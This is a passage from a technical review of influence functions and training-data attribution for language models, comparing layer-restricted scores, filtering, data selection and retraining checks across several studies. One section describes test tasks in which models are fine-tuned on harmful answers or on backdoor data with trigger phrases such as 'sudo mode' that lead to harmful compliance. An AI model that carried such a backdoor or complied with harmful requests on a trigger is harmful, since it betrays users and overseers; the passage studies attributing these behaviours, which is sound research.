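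Filtering generally worked, but on Llama-3.2 none of the averaged scores beat random removal, whichever layers they came from. Better filtering could have helped substantially, because removing every mislabelled example, plus randomly chosen clean examples amounting to 10% of the data, raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 82.2%. The scores ranked many mislabelled examples at the top as well as at the bottom, so filtering from the bottom missed the ones at the top.

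In an appendix, Vitel and Chhabra tried again with single adapter matrices from two Llama layers, chosen because they were good at finding the flipped labels. Removing data by cosine scores, combined by a voting rule, beat random removal with p-values of 0.007 and 0.009. But they tested 18 combinations of layer, score and aggregation rule, and a standard correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below 0.003, so the improvement needs an independent test.

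### Cancellation in larger models

In Vitel and Chhabra's measurements, the embeddings again had the least cancellation, with average ratios between 2.2 and 3.5. The ratio reached 20.5 for Mistral's classification head. But within each group of layers, the ratio's Spearman correlation with accuracy after filtering was only between −0.3 and 0.3. If high cancellation reliably made the scores worse, these correlations should have been clearly negative.

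They also give a theorem showing that adding a weight with high cancellation to a TracIn score can widen the gap between a mislabelled example and a clean one. Suppose the two examples have gradients of 1 and −0.5 on an ordinary weight, and 2 and −1.99 on a high-cancellation weight. For a validation example with gradients of 1 and 0.5 on the two weights, the ordinary weight alone separates the examples by 1.5, and both weights together separate them by about 3.5.

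If the validation gradient on the second weight is −0.5, the gap shrinks to about 0.5. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that such cases exist. Their proof also assumes that some validation examples have gradients pointing the same way on both weights, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The theorem therefore disproves a universal rule against high-cancellation weights, but it doesn't show how often those weights help. The weak correlations are more useful evidence against relying on the ratio, at least for filtering.

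### Votes instead of averages

Averaging can let a few validation examples or layers with very large gradients determine the result. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives, both using only validation examples that the model classifies correctly. The first ranks all the training examples separately for each validation example and layer, then adds up the ranks. The second assigns votes for each validation example and layer, with $k$ votes for the lowest-scoring training example, $k-1$ for the next, and so on down to zero. Filtering then removes the training examples with the most votes.

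Voting improved TracIn and DataInf substantially on Mistral. TracIn on the classification head rose from rank 12 to rank 1, and the win rate of DataInf on layers 0–7 rose from 0.57 to 0.84. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the eight tasks:

| Layers scored | TracIn, averaged | TracIn, votes | DataInf, averaged | DataInf, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
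| Attention layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 78.2 |

For comparison, random removal gave 73.6%, and removing all the mislabelled examples plus some clean ones gave 81.9%.

When Vitel and Chhabra combined scores by averaging, a well-chosen group of layers clearly beat the all-layer score, but the difference nearly disappeared with voting. Under voting, using the first eight attention layers instead of the head changed TracIn's accuracy by only about one point. Much of the apparent difference between layers on Mistral therefore came from the method of combining scores. The all-layer TracIn average matches the head's, which suggests that large gradients in the head dominated the sum.

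Voting helped the head even though no other layer was used, so most of that gain must come from combining validation examples differently. Voting probably helps because it counts only the training examples near the bottom of each list. Ignoring misclassified validation examples doesn't explain the gain, because adding up ranks also ignores them and gave the head only 70.6%. Voting doesn't always help, though, and on Mistral it lowered the accuracy of cosine scores for layers 8–15 from 74.5% to 72.5%.

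Vitel and Chhabra also looked for a way to choose layers without retraining. Their measure, the noise detection rate, is the share of flipped labels that fall in the lowest-scoring 30% of the data. With averaged scores, its correlation with accuracy after filtering was between 0.4 and 0.7. With voting, the correlation was 0.7 to 0.9 for TracIn and DataInf on RoBERTa-Large and Mistral, but only 0.5 to 0.6 on Llama.

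The rate is more useful than the cancellation ratio for this purpose, but the experimenter has to know which labels are wrong, which is rarely possible unless the errors were planted. We should also expect a high correlation when mislabelled examples are the main problem with the training set. Such a correlation supports using the rate to choose a noise filter, but it is not evidence that the same layers predict the effect of removing a correctly labelled document.

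The best layers seem to change with the task. Vitel and Chhabra also tested whether scores from Qwen and Mistral matched test instructions with training instructions of the same category. The best results generally came from layers 20–24, later than the best layers for filtering. This test involved no retraining, so it adds only to the evidence that layer rankings don't carry over from one purpose to another.

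### Selecting instruction data from one layer

Developers can also keep the top of a ranking instead of deleting the bottom. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* does this for instruction tuning of LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. The method, called CIGA, first fine-tunes the model briefly on a random 5% of the data. It then looks for a layer whose gradients are strong but change little when someone rewords the validation examples without changing their meaning. The score for layer $l$ is

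$$S_l = \hat\mu_l - 0.7\,\hat\sigma_l$$

where $\hat\mu_l$ is the average size of the layer's update and $\hat\sigma_l$ is its variation across rewordings, both standardised across layers. On LLaMA-2 the rule chose layers between 12 and 16 of 32, depending on the task, and on Qwen3 between 18 and 23 of 36. CIGA ranks the training examples by how well their gradients in the chosen layer match those of the validation examples, and combines this ranking with text similarity. Retraining starts again from the base model, using only the top 5% of examples.

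The ablation without text similarity is the relevant one for layer restriction. Average scores over five benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Selection method | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 45.73 | 72.37 |
| TracIn, all layers | 46.16 | 72.16 |
| LESS, all layers | 46.39 | 72.98 |
| One chosen layer | 47.15 | 73.26 |
| One chosen layer plus text similarity | 47.84 | 73.40 |

Selecting data with one layer matched or slightly beat selecting with all layers on these benchmarks. Averaging the gradient similarities of the three or five best layers changed the result by at most 0.22 points. But the differences between methods are small. Individual benchmark scores had standard deviations of up to 1.6 points over three runs, and the paper reports no significant advantage over LESS on Qwen3, even for the full method.

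The paper's layer-by-layer test uses LLaMA-2-7B and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It selects data using every third layer in turn, retrains on each selection and compares the resulting accuracy with the layer score. The score peaked around layer 15, within the range of middle layers that also gave good accuracy, and the score and accuracy curves had similar shapes. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. The test covers only one model and one benchmark, but it supports the rule as a sensible way to pick a layer for data selection and broadly agrees with the filtering results on Qwen and Mistral.

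It also measured how much the selected data changed when someone reworded the validation examples. On LLaMA-2, two selections made with the single layer overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 48% for LESS.

Benchmark accuracy can depend very little on the choice of training data. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions, the sets that LESS selected for LLaMA-2 overlapped by only 23% on average after rewording. Yet training on data chosen by LESS gave an accuracy of 74.50%, and training on a random selection gave 74.47%. A good benchmark result is therefore little evidence that the scores of individual examples were right.

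### What the disagreement over layers is about

The results of Yeh and colleagues and of Vitel and Chhabra conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Yeh and colleagues removed at most 100 of 50,000 examples in their two smaller tasks and measured the effect on one prediction at a time. Vitel and Chhabra removed up to 1,350 of 4,500 examples and measured accuracy on a whole test set. Shared words may help a score find the few training comments that affect the prediction for one particular comment, while a score averaged over 500 validation examples mainly has to recognise bad labels.

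Another difference is that Yeh and colleagues trained the embeddings in their main experiments, while Vitel and Chhabra froze them. In the latter case, any direct effect of a training example had to pass through the adapters or the head. The results of both studies favour embeddings over the last layer where the set-ups are closest, with TracIn on a RoBERTa model.

A score can do well in either design without predicting the size or order of individual effects, and bulk filtering is especially easy to do well on. In the GLUE experiment with 4,500 examples, suppose a score gives −1 to each of the 900 mislabelled examples and 0 to every other example. Removing the lowest 30% would delete all 900 and a random 450 of the rest. This is the reference procedure that Vitel and Chhabra use as an upper bound, so the score would match the best result they expect from any method. But because it has only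 two values and is the same for every query, it would be useless for tracing why the model gave one particular answer.

Deletion experiments could test fidelity more directly with little extra retraining. Yeh and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Koh and others that correlated the summed influence of a removed group with the actual change in loss. An experimenter could run the same comparison on sets chosen by a restricted score and sets chosen by an all-layer score, using both scores to predict the change for every set.

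## Reported failures on large language models, and checks by retraining

Influence functions often fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining, even in small networks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report that influence functions also do badly on models with 7 billion parameters, where a much simpler score does better. Their tests mostly check whether the top-ranked training examples are of the expected kind. Two later studies trained smaller models from scratch with and without chosen data, and their results are more favourable to influence functions.

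### Three tasks with known answers

Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The adapters' dimensions imply about 2.1 million trained weights in Llama-2, or 0.03% of the model. The scores use only the gradients of the adapter weights.

They compared three influence scores. The simplest, which they call Hessian-free, is the product of the training and query gradients. LiSSA adds curvature through ten steps of an iterative solver. DataInf inverts the curvature of each training example separately and averages the results, instead of inverting the average. The baseline, RepSim, compares the final layer's activations at the last token of each text and uses no gradients.

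For the first task, they mixed 20 pairs of harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions. The harmless counts come from their results table; the text gives 20, 120 and 240. Fine-tuning on a mixture raised Llama-2's compliance with new harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%. For one of these harmful responses, a good score should rank the 20 harmful training examples first.

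The second task uses three datasets of 1,000 examples each: sentences expressing one of five emotions, ten kinds of sentence transformation, and ten kinds of arithmetic problem. The correct attributions are the training examples from the query's class. In the third task, the model learns from the training data to answer harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", and the correct attributions are the training examples with the query's trigger.

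Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example is right. Coverage is the share of right examples among the top $c$, where $c$ is the size of the right group. A random ranking would score the group's share of the training data on both. These are the results for Llama-2 in percent, with accuracy before coverage:

| Task | Chance | Gradient product | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 50 | 95.0, 65.4 | 92.5, 58.8 | 97.5, 97.9 |
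| 20 harmful, 60 harmless | 25 | 29.2, 32.8 | 52.5, 24.0 | 97.5, 49.7 |
| 20 harmful, 230 harmless | 8 | 0.1, 13.4 | 7.3, 13.6 | 97.7, 51.3 |
| Emotions | 20 | 26.7, 23.3 | 33.2, 27.5 | 88.5, 48.0 |
| Sentence transformations | 10 | 14.0, 12.6 | 39.0, 24.4 | 100, 98.3 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 98.0, 85.1 | 99.0, 85.2 | 100, 100 |
| One trigger | 50 | 72.0, 73.0 | 73.0, 76.0 | 100, 99.9 |
| Three triggers | 25 | 32.7, 21.4 | 52.0, 35.4 | 100, 99.1 |
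| Five triggers | 17 | 42.6, 24.8 | 26.0, 26.9 | 100, 91.3 |

The chance levels for triggers assume an equally large group of examples without a trigger. LiSSA's results were usually within one point of the gradient product's. RepSim had the highest accuracy in every row and also on Mistral.

The coverage figures suggest that influence functions don't do well when half the data is harmful, although Li, Zhao and colleagues say they do. On Mistral, the gradient product covered 52.1% of the harmful examples and DataInf covered 42.5%, where chance is 50%. With 230 harmless examples, RepSim's coverage on Mistral fell to 16.1%, although its top-ranked example was right 96% of the time.

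The accuracy of 0.1% is below the 8% expected by chance, most likely because a few harmless examples have such large gradients that they rank first for almost every query. In the paper's illustration, both LiSSA and the gradient product trace an answer about insider trading to a text explaining linear regression.

### Whether the labels match real effects

Retraining supports the labels for the harmful data. Llama-2 complied with only 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples as a group did cause the behaviour. A score that ranks them no better than chance therefore fails to detect a real effect.

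The labels are less convincing in the other tasks. Every trigger in the backdoor data leads to harmful compliance, so an example with a different trigger could affect the query's answer, yet attributing the answer to that example counts as a mistake. Similarly, a training sentence labelled "angry" could change how the model classifies a borderline sad one.

In one experiment, Li, Zhao and colleagues did retrain, collecting each method's top-ranked examples for all the validation queries and fine-tuning new models on each collection. RepSim's selections gave the best accuracy on emotions and sentence transformations, while on arithmetic every method's selection did about as well as the full data. The experiment tests how well the scores work for choosing training data, but it doesn't compare predicted effects with actual ones.

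### Inverse-curvature error

The first of the paper's three explanations is that the curvature correction has almost no effect in large models. It rests on a theorem which states that if the rank of $H$ is much smaller than the number of weights, then

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

with an error of about $\|H\|/\lambda^2$. An influence score would then be just a gradient product multiplied by a constant.

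But the proof uses a series that converges only if the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is below $\lambda$, and low rank doesn't ensure that. If $H$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 and the damping $\lambda$ is 0.1, the correct factor along that direction is about 0.1, while the theorem gives 10.

Li, Zhao and colleagues say they follow the damping of Grosse and colleagues, who set it to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. If only 1% of directions have any curvature, their eigenvalues average 100 times the overall mean, or 1,000 times the damping. So under this rule, lower rank makes the approximation worse. The flat directions don't improve it, because with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the training gradients lie entirely in the directions with curvature.

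The solvers better explain the similar results. If the largest curvature is scaled to 1, ten steps of LiSSA multiply the gradient by about 10 along a direction with curvature 0.01, while the exact inverse multiplies it by 100. LiSSA would need more steps to separate such directions from even flatter ones.

DataInf can fail differently, by barely correcting for curvature. Suppose 100 training examples have gradients at right angles to each other, each with a squared length of 100, and the damping is 0.1. The average curvature along each gradient is 1, so each gradient should be multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Ignoring curvature would make the factor 10, and DataInf makes it 9.9, because 99 of the 100 inverses it averages contain no curvature in that direction.

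The experiments are therefore good evidence against these low-compute approximations on adapter weights. They don't include EK-FAC and can't show that accurate curvature would make no difference.

### Convergence and parameter change

The second explanation is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. RepSim stayed accurate, while DataInf and the gradient product had low, unstable accuracy that rose and fell together. An example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it, so after up to 50 epochs on a small mixture, the few examples the model still fits badly could dominate the ranking.

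That instability is a drawback for anyone who has only the final model, but it is less clear that convergence causes it. The correct answers in the test are the same at every checkpoint, but the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which influence functions approximate in neural networks, changes with the weights. Comparing the scores with the PBRF at several checkpoints would distinguish poor estimates from changes in the quantity being estimated.

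Li, Zhao and colleagues consider the third explanation the most fundamental: influence functions measure changes in parameters, which needn't match changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmful, harmless and mixed data and measured how far the weights moved:

| Models compared | Difference in harmful compliance | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original and harmless | 0.24 points | 0.13 |
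| Original and harmful | 90.71 points | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 points | 0.11 |
| Harmless and harmful | 90.47 points | 0.18 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 points | 0.16 |

Distance doesn't predict behaviour here. But an influence score multiplies the shift in the weights by the query gradient, so it depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length. If that gradient is (1, 0), a shift of (0.13, 0) changes the output by 0.13, while a shift of (0, 0.13) has the same length but doesn't change the output.

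The distances in the table fit this account. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning each moved the weights by 0.13, and the resulting models are 0.18 apart, so the two shifts are almost at right angles. The harmful and mixed models are also far apart relative to how far each moved, yet they behave alike. This supports the paper's more general point that different weights can produce the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that a score computed around one of those models is wrong.

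### Whether adding up the layers hid the signal

The scores include every weight that training changed, so missing layers can't explain the failure. But adding up the terms from all 64 adapters may have hidden a usable signal in some layers.

Vitel and Chhabra's filtering experiments make this reply plausible, because changing how they combined layers and validation examples greatly improved the all-layer TracIn score on Mistral. But those experiments used flipped labels in language-understanding tasks, and neither Vitel and Chhabra nor Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the reply on the harmful-data, class or backdoor tasks. Someone could test it without further retraining by keeping each adapter's term separate, choosing layers on one set of queries and measuring accuracy on another.

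RepSim's success shows that the final activations contain the information these tasks require. Those activations are also a factor in the output layer's gradient. Li, Zhao and colleagues froze that layer and left it out of the scores, but Yeh and colleagues got useful scores from embeddings that were frozen during training. A score from the frozen output layer would therefore be worth adding to the comparison, even though it wouldn't estimate the effect of retraining that layer.

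### DATE-LM's comparison with simple baselines

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of three applications: selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. They chose applications over the linear datamodeling score (LDS) because LDS requires hundreds of retraining runs on random subsets, which they consider infeasible for larger models.

For pretraining selection, a 1-billion-parameter model was trained for 200 steps on 100,000 selected web documents, starting from a checkpoint at 10,000 or 30,000 steps. From the earlier checkpoint, the average over seven benchmarks was 46.73% for random selection, 47.56% for selection by the cosine between gradients, and 47.73% for a classifier that rates educational value. From the later one, the averages were 49.83%, 50.26% and 50.63%. The differences between these averages are small, and a method could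 do worse than random selection if the amount of randomness in its selection was badly chosen. The gradient method took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier took 1.07 times as much.

Gradient cosine did worse than random selection at choosing fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B. The model scored 58.4% on the MMLU exam and 57.8% on GSM8K arithmetic problems with data chosen by gradient cosine, compared with averages of 60.2% and 59.6% over three random selections. With data chosen by a weighted version of representation similarity, it scored 62.4% and 59.6%.

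To test toxicity filtering, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added safe refusals that resemble the unsafe examples in style. They scored rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get about 0.01 at most. To test attribution of facts, they measured the share of the supporting examples that ranked in the top 50. They replaced names in these examples with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would help less in finding them.

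| Score | 1B: unsafe data | 1B: with refusals | 1B: facts | 8B: unsafe data | 8B: with refusals | 8B: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | – | – | 0.236 | – | – | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
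| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 | – | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 | – | – | – |

The models are Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every score is far better than random at finding unsafe data, so a method "fails" here only relative to the alternatives. Representation similarity (RepSim) is the best score in the table, but its results fall sharply on both models when refusals share the unsafe examples' style. The results of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, barely change (0.827 and 0.817). RepSim's near-perfect results on the harmful-data task of Li, Zhao and colleagues may therefore be partly due to how different the harmful examples looked.

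Gradient scores do better on facts. On the older Pythia-1B, LESS found 50.0% of the evidence, compared with 37.6% for representation similarity and 30.5% for word matching. On the 8B model, gradient cosine and representation similarity performed similarly.

Cosines did better than plain gradient products throughout the table. A cosine doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so one badly fitted example can't dominate every ranking. Using cosines might have fixed some of the below-chance results in the earlier study, whichever layers it used. But a cosine also discards information about how large the effect of removing an example would be.

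EK-FAC improved on the plain gradient product by 0.059 in the first column and by much less in the next two. A better curvature approximation alone didn't make a gradient product competitive in these tests.

Jiao and colleagues don't specify in their main text which layers or weight matrices each score covers, beyond the use of LoRA for fine-tuning selection. They also report no results by layer there, so the main text provides no evidence for or against layer restriction. In their retraining checks, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic made the model safer, and the largest changes in the model's factual predictions came from removing the evidence that attribution methods found.

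### Training with and without the target data

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which training data a good influence score should identify. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had a chosen property removed. They then took the queries that only the first model got right and checked whether influence scores traced them to the removed sentences.

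The four grammatical properties were reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself"), words such as "anymore" that need a negation, quantifiers after "there are", and word order in questions. Each query is a pair of sentences, one grammatical ($s^+$) and one not ($s^-$). The ranking uses the difference between a training sentence's influence on the two:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

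This cancels much of what the two sentences share. For reflexives and negation-dependent words, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone wasn't enough. A score can therefore look bad because of how the query is defined, even if the gradients contain the right information.

The largest model was a GPT-2-medium trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and the candidates were a sample of 5 million sentences. The last three columns give the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the target property. GradSim is the cosine similarity between gradients and doesn't use curvature.

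| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Queries kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words needing negation | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are" quantifiers | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC beat GradSim on all four properties, which is evidence against the idea that curvature stops mattering in large language models. The choice among good curvature estimates mattered less. In a smaller comparison, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% and K-FAC 55.9%, and reducing the damping tenfold changed either average by less than one percentage point.

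A word-matching baseline found reflexives perfectly, because the two sentences in each pair differ in the reflexive. It matched the best influence score on question word order and did worse than that score on the other two.

Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues tested relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed sentences that mention both entities, as well as sentences that mention one of the rarer entities. For facts with enough support in the corpus, this lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% in a model trained on Wikipedia, and from 18.8% to 15.1% in the 5.6-billion-token model. For every method, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities. For K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both and 66% mentioned only one.

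Each condition had one trained model, so some queries could have changed from right to wrong by chance. The accuracies give a rough check on this. For reflexives, 354 queries went from right to wrong, but the number of correct answers fell by only 251 out of 1,000, so another 103 queries must have gone from wrong to right. For "there are" quantifiers, only one query went from wrong to right. The reflexive queries may therefore include many that don't depend on the removed sentences, which would lower the measured precision of even a perfect attribution score.

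Sindlinger and colleagues list the single seed, small models, single architecture, imperfect filters and sampling of candidate sentences as limitations. They also didn't retrain without the top-ranked sentences. Many of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the target property had a related one, as in "the boy hurt his knee" for a reflexive query. The test counts these as misses, although they may have contributed to what the model learned.

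K-FAC covered every linear layer except the output head, and it left out the token embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, and that matrix holds about 52 million of this model's 356 million weights. Training changed the matrix too, so the test compared layer-restricted scores with full retraining. It had no scores that included the matrix for comparison.

### Removing the top-ranked sentences from 270 models

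Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied how language models learn 15 grammatical patterns from sentences that don't contain them. They trained five models of 67 million parameters, each from different initial weights, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They then scored every sentence with EK-FAC and removed the ones that ranked highest.

The query combines several hundred sentence pairs for each pattern. If $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, each pair contributes a loss of

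$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A pair the model already gets right with confidence counts for little: its gradient has a weight of 0.05 at $m = 3$, compared with 0.5 at $m = 0$. The score for training sentence $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{q^\top B\, g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top B\, g_i}}$$

where $q$ is the query gradient, $g_i$ the training gradient and $B$ the approximate inverse curvature. The denominator keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating.

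For each pattern and starting model, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not directly contain the pattern (about 2.5% of the corpus), then retrained from scratch with the same initial weights and data order. Other runs removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, sentences chosen by word matching, or direct examples of the pattern. The sentence pairs used for testing had not been used in the scoring.

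Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 75 combinations of pattern and model. Averaged over the five models, the additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen for another pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the high-scoring sentences weren't simply generally useful text.

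Five patterns had enough direct examples for the full comparison. The figures are accuracies in percent after removing each group:

| Pattern | Nothing removed | Random | Word matching | Direct examples | High-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| The same, across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| The same, across another noun | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
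| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Quantifiers such as "more than" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

The high-scoring sentences had a larger effect than direct examples of the same pattern. A test that counts only direct examples as correct would have marked all of the high-scoring sentences as errors. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random, and high-scoring ones might have had a larger effect.

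On four patterns, accuracy fell from above 50% to below it, in one case from 55.4% to 6.3%. A model that had failed to learn a pattern should be right about half the time on these pairs. Removing only the sentences that push towards the right answer leaves those that push towards the wrong one, so a large drop doesn't by itself show that the model lost knowledge. Dai and colleagues also caution that, for weakly learned patterns, the removal may only shift preferences tied to the test sentences' templates.

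Removing only the top 20,000 sentences for two patterns caused additional drops of 5.4 and 1.9 points, compared with 8.6 and 3.2 for removing all 60,000. The first third accounted for about 60% of the effect, which suggests that the order within the group was also informative.

Dai and colleagues say the check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of a retraining effect. They add that influence functions may miss redundant groups of sentences. They also say that the models and corpus are small, and that they didn't systematically study how the number of sentences removed affects the results.

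The scores cover the attention and feed-forward matrices but not the embeddings, normalisation layers or output layer. The covered matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, or 42%, calculated from the model's dimensions. Retraining changed all the weights. A restricted score can therefore identify a group of sentences whose removal has a large, specific effect under full retraining, even when the score leaves out more than half the weights.

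### What the conflicting results say about layers

The negative and positive results rest on different measures. For Li, Zhao and colleagues, failure means that top-ranked examples don't share a label with the query. In most of the DATE-LM tests, it means that a method uses more compute than a baseline and does no better. The grammar study tests only whether 60,000 sentences together matter more than 60,000 others, so the score can be wrong about single sentences. A noisy score could pass that test and still rank a harmful document badly.

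None of these studies compares restricted scores with all-layer scores on the same retrained models. Scores that included every trained weight did badly in the fine-tuning experiments of Li, Zhao and colleagues, while scores that left out the embeddings did well in the grammar study. This contrast isn't evidence for restriction, because the studies also differ in how they computed curvature, whether they normalised the gradients, and whether they traced one output or several hundred pairs at once. The grammar study does show that a score can be useful without including every weight that training changed. It is unknown how much better its scores would have been with the embeddings included.

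### Small models and large ones

The studies differ in training and methods as well as model size, so they can't support the conclusion that influence functions work on models with 67 million parameters and fail on models with 7 billion. The larger models were fine-tuned on at most a few thousand examples, while the smaller ones were trained from scratch on millions of sentences.

DATE-LM comes closest to a controlled comparison of model sizes. From the 1B to the 8B Llama model, gradient cosine got worse at finding unsafe data (0.686 to 0.567) but slightly better at finding facts (0.584 to 0.626). The plain gradient product got worse at both. If size were the main problem, both methods should have got worse on both tasks. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

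Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khaddaj and others, who found that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. This is a reason to expect the sentences that matter to a small model to matter to a larger one, but not to expect an approximate score to stay equally accurate. Grosse and colleagues also found that the most influential sequences for larger models share fewer words with the query. A choice of layers that works when shared words explain much of the influence, such as embeddings only, might therefore work less well for larger models.

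Most researchers don't have enough compute to repeat the grammar study on a large model. The study's training runs took about 5,700 GPU-hours, while fitting and scoring took 190. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 100 times as many weights as the study's model, so the same runs on the same small corpus would need on the order of half a million GPU-hours.

Checking scores by retraining is more practical for fine-tuning. The largest harmful-data mixture of Li, Zhao and colleagues has only 250 examples, and Sun and colleagues have retrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on random subsets to compute the LDS. Someone could fine-tune Llama-2 on a hundred random halves of the mixture and test the score from each adapter against the same retrained models. That would show whether the scores fail to predict the results of retraining or only disagree with the labels, and whether any single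 layer's score predicts those results better than the sum does.
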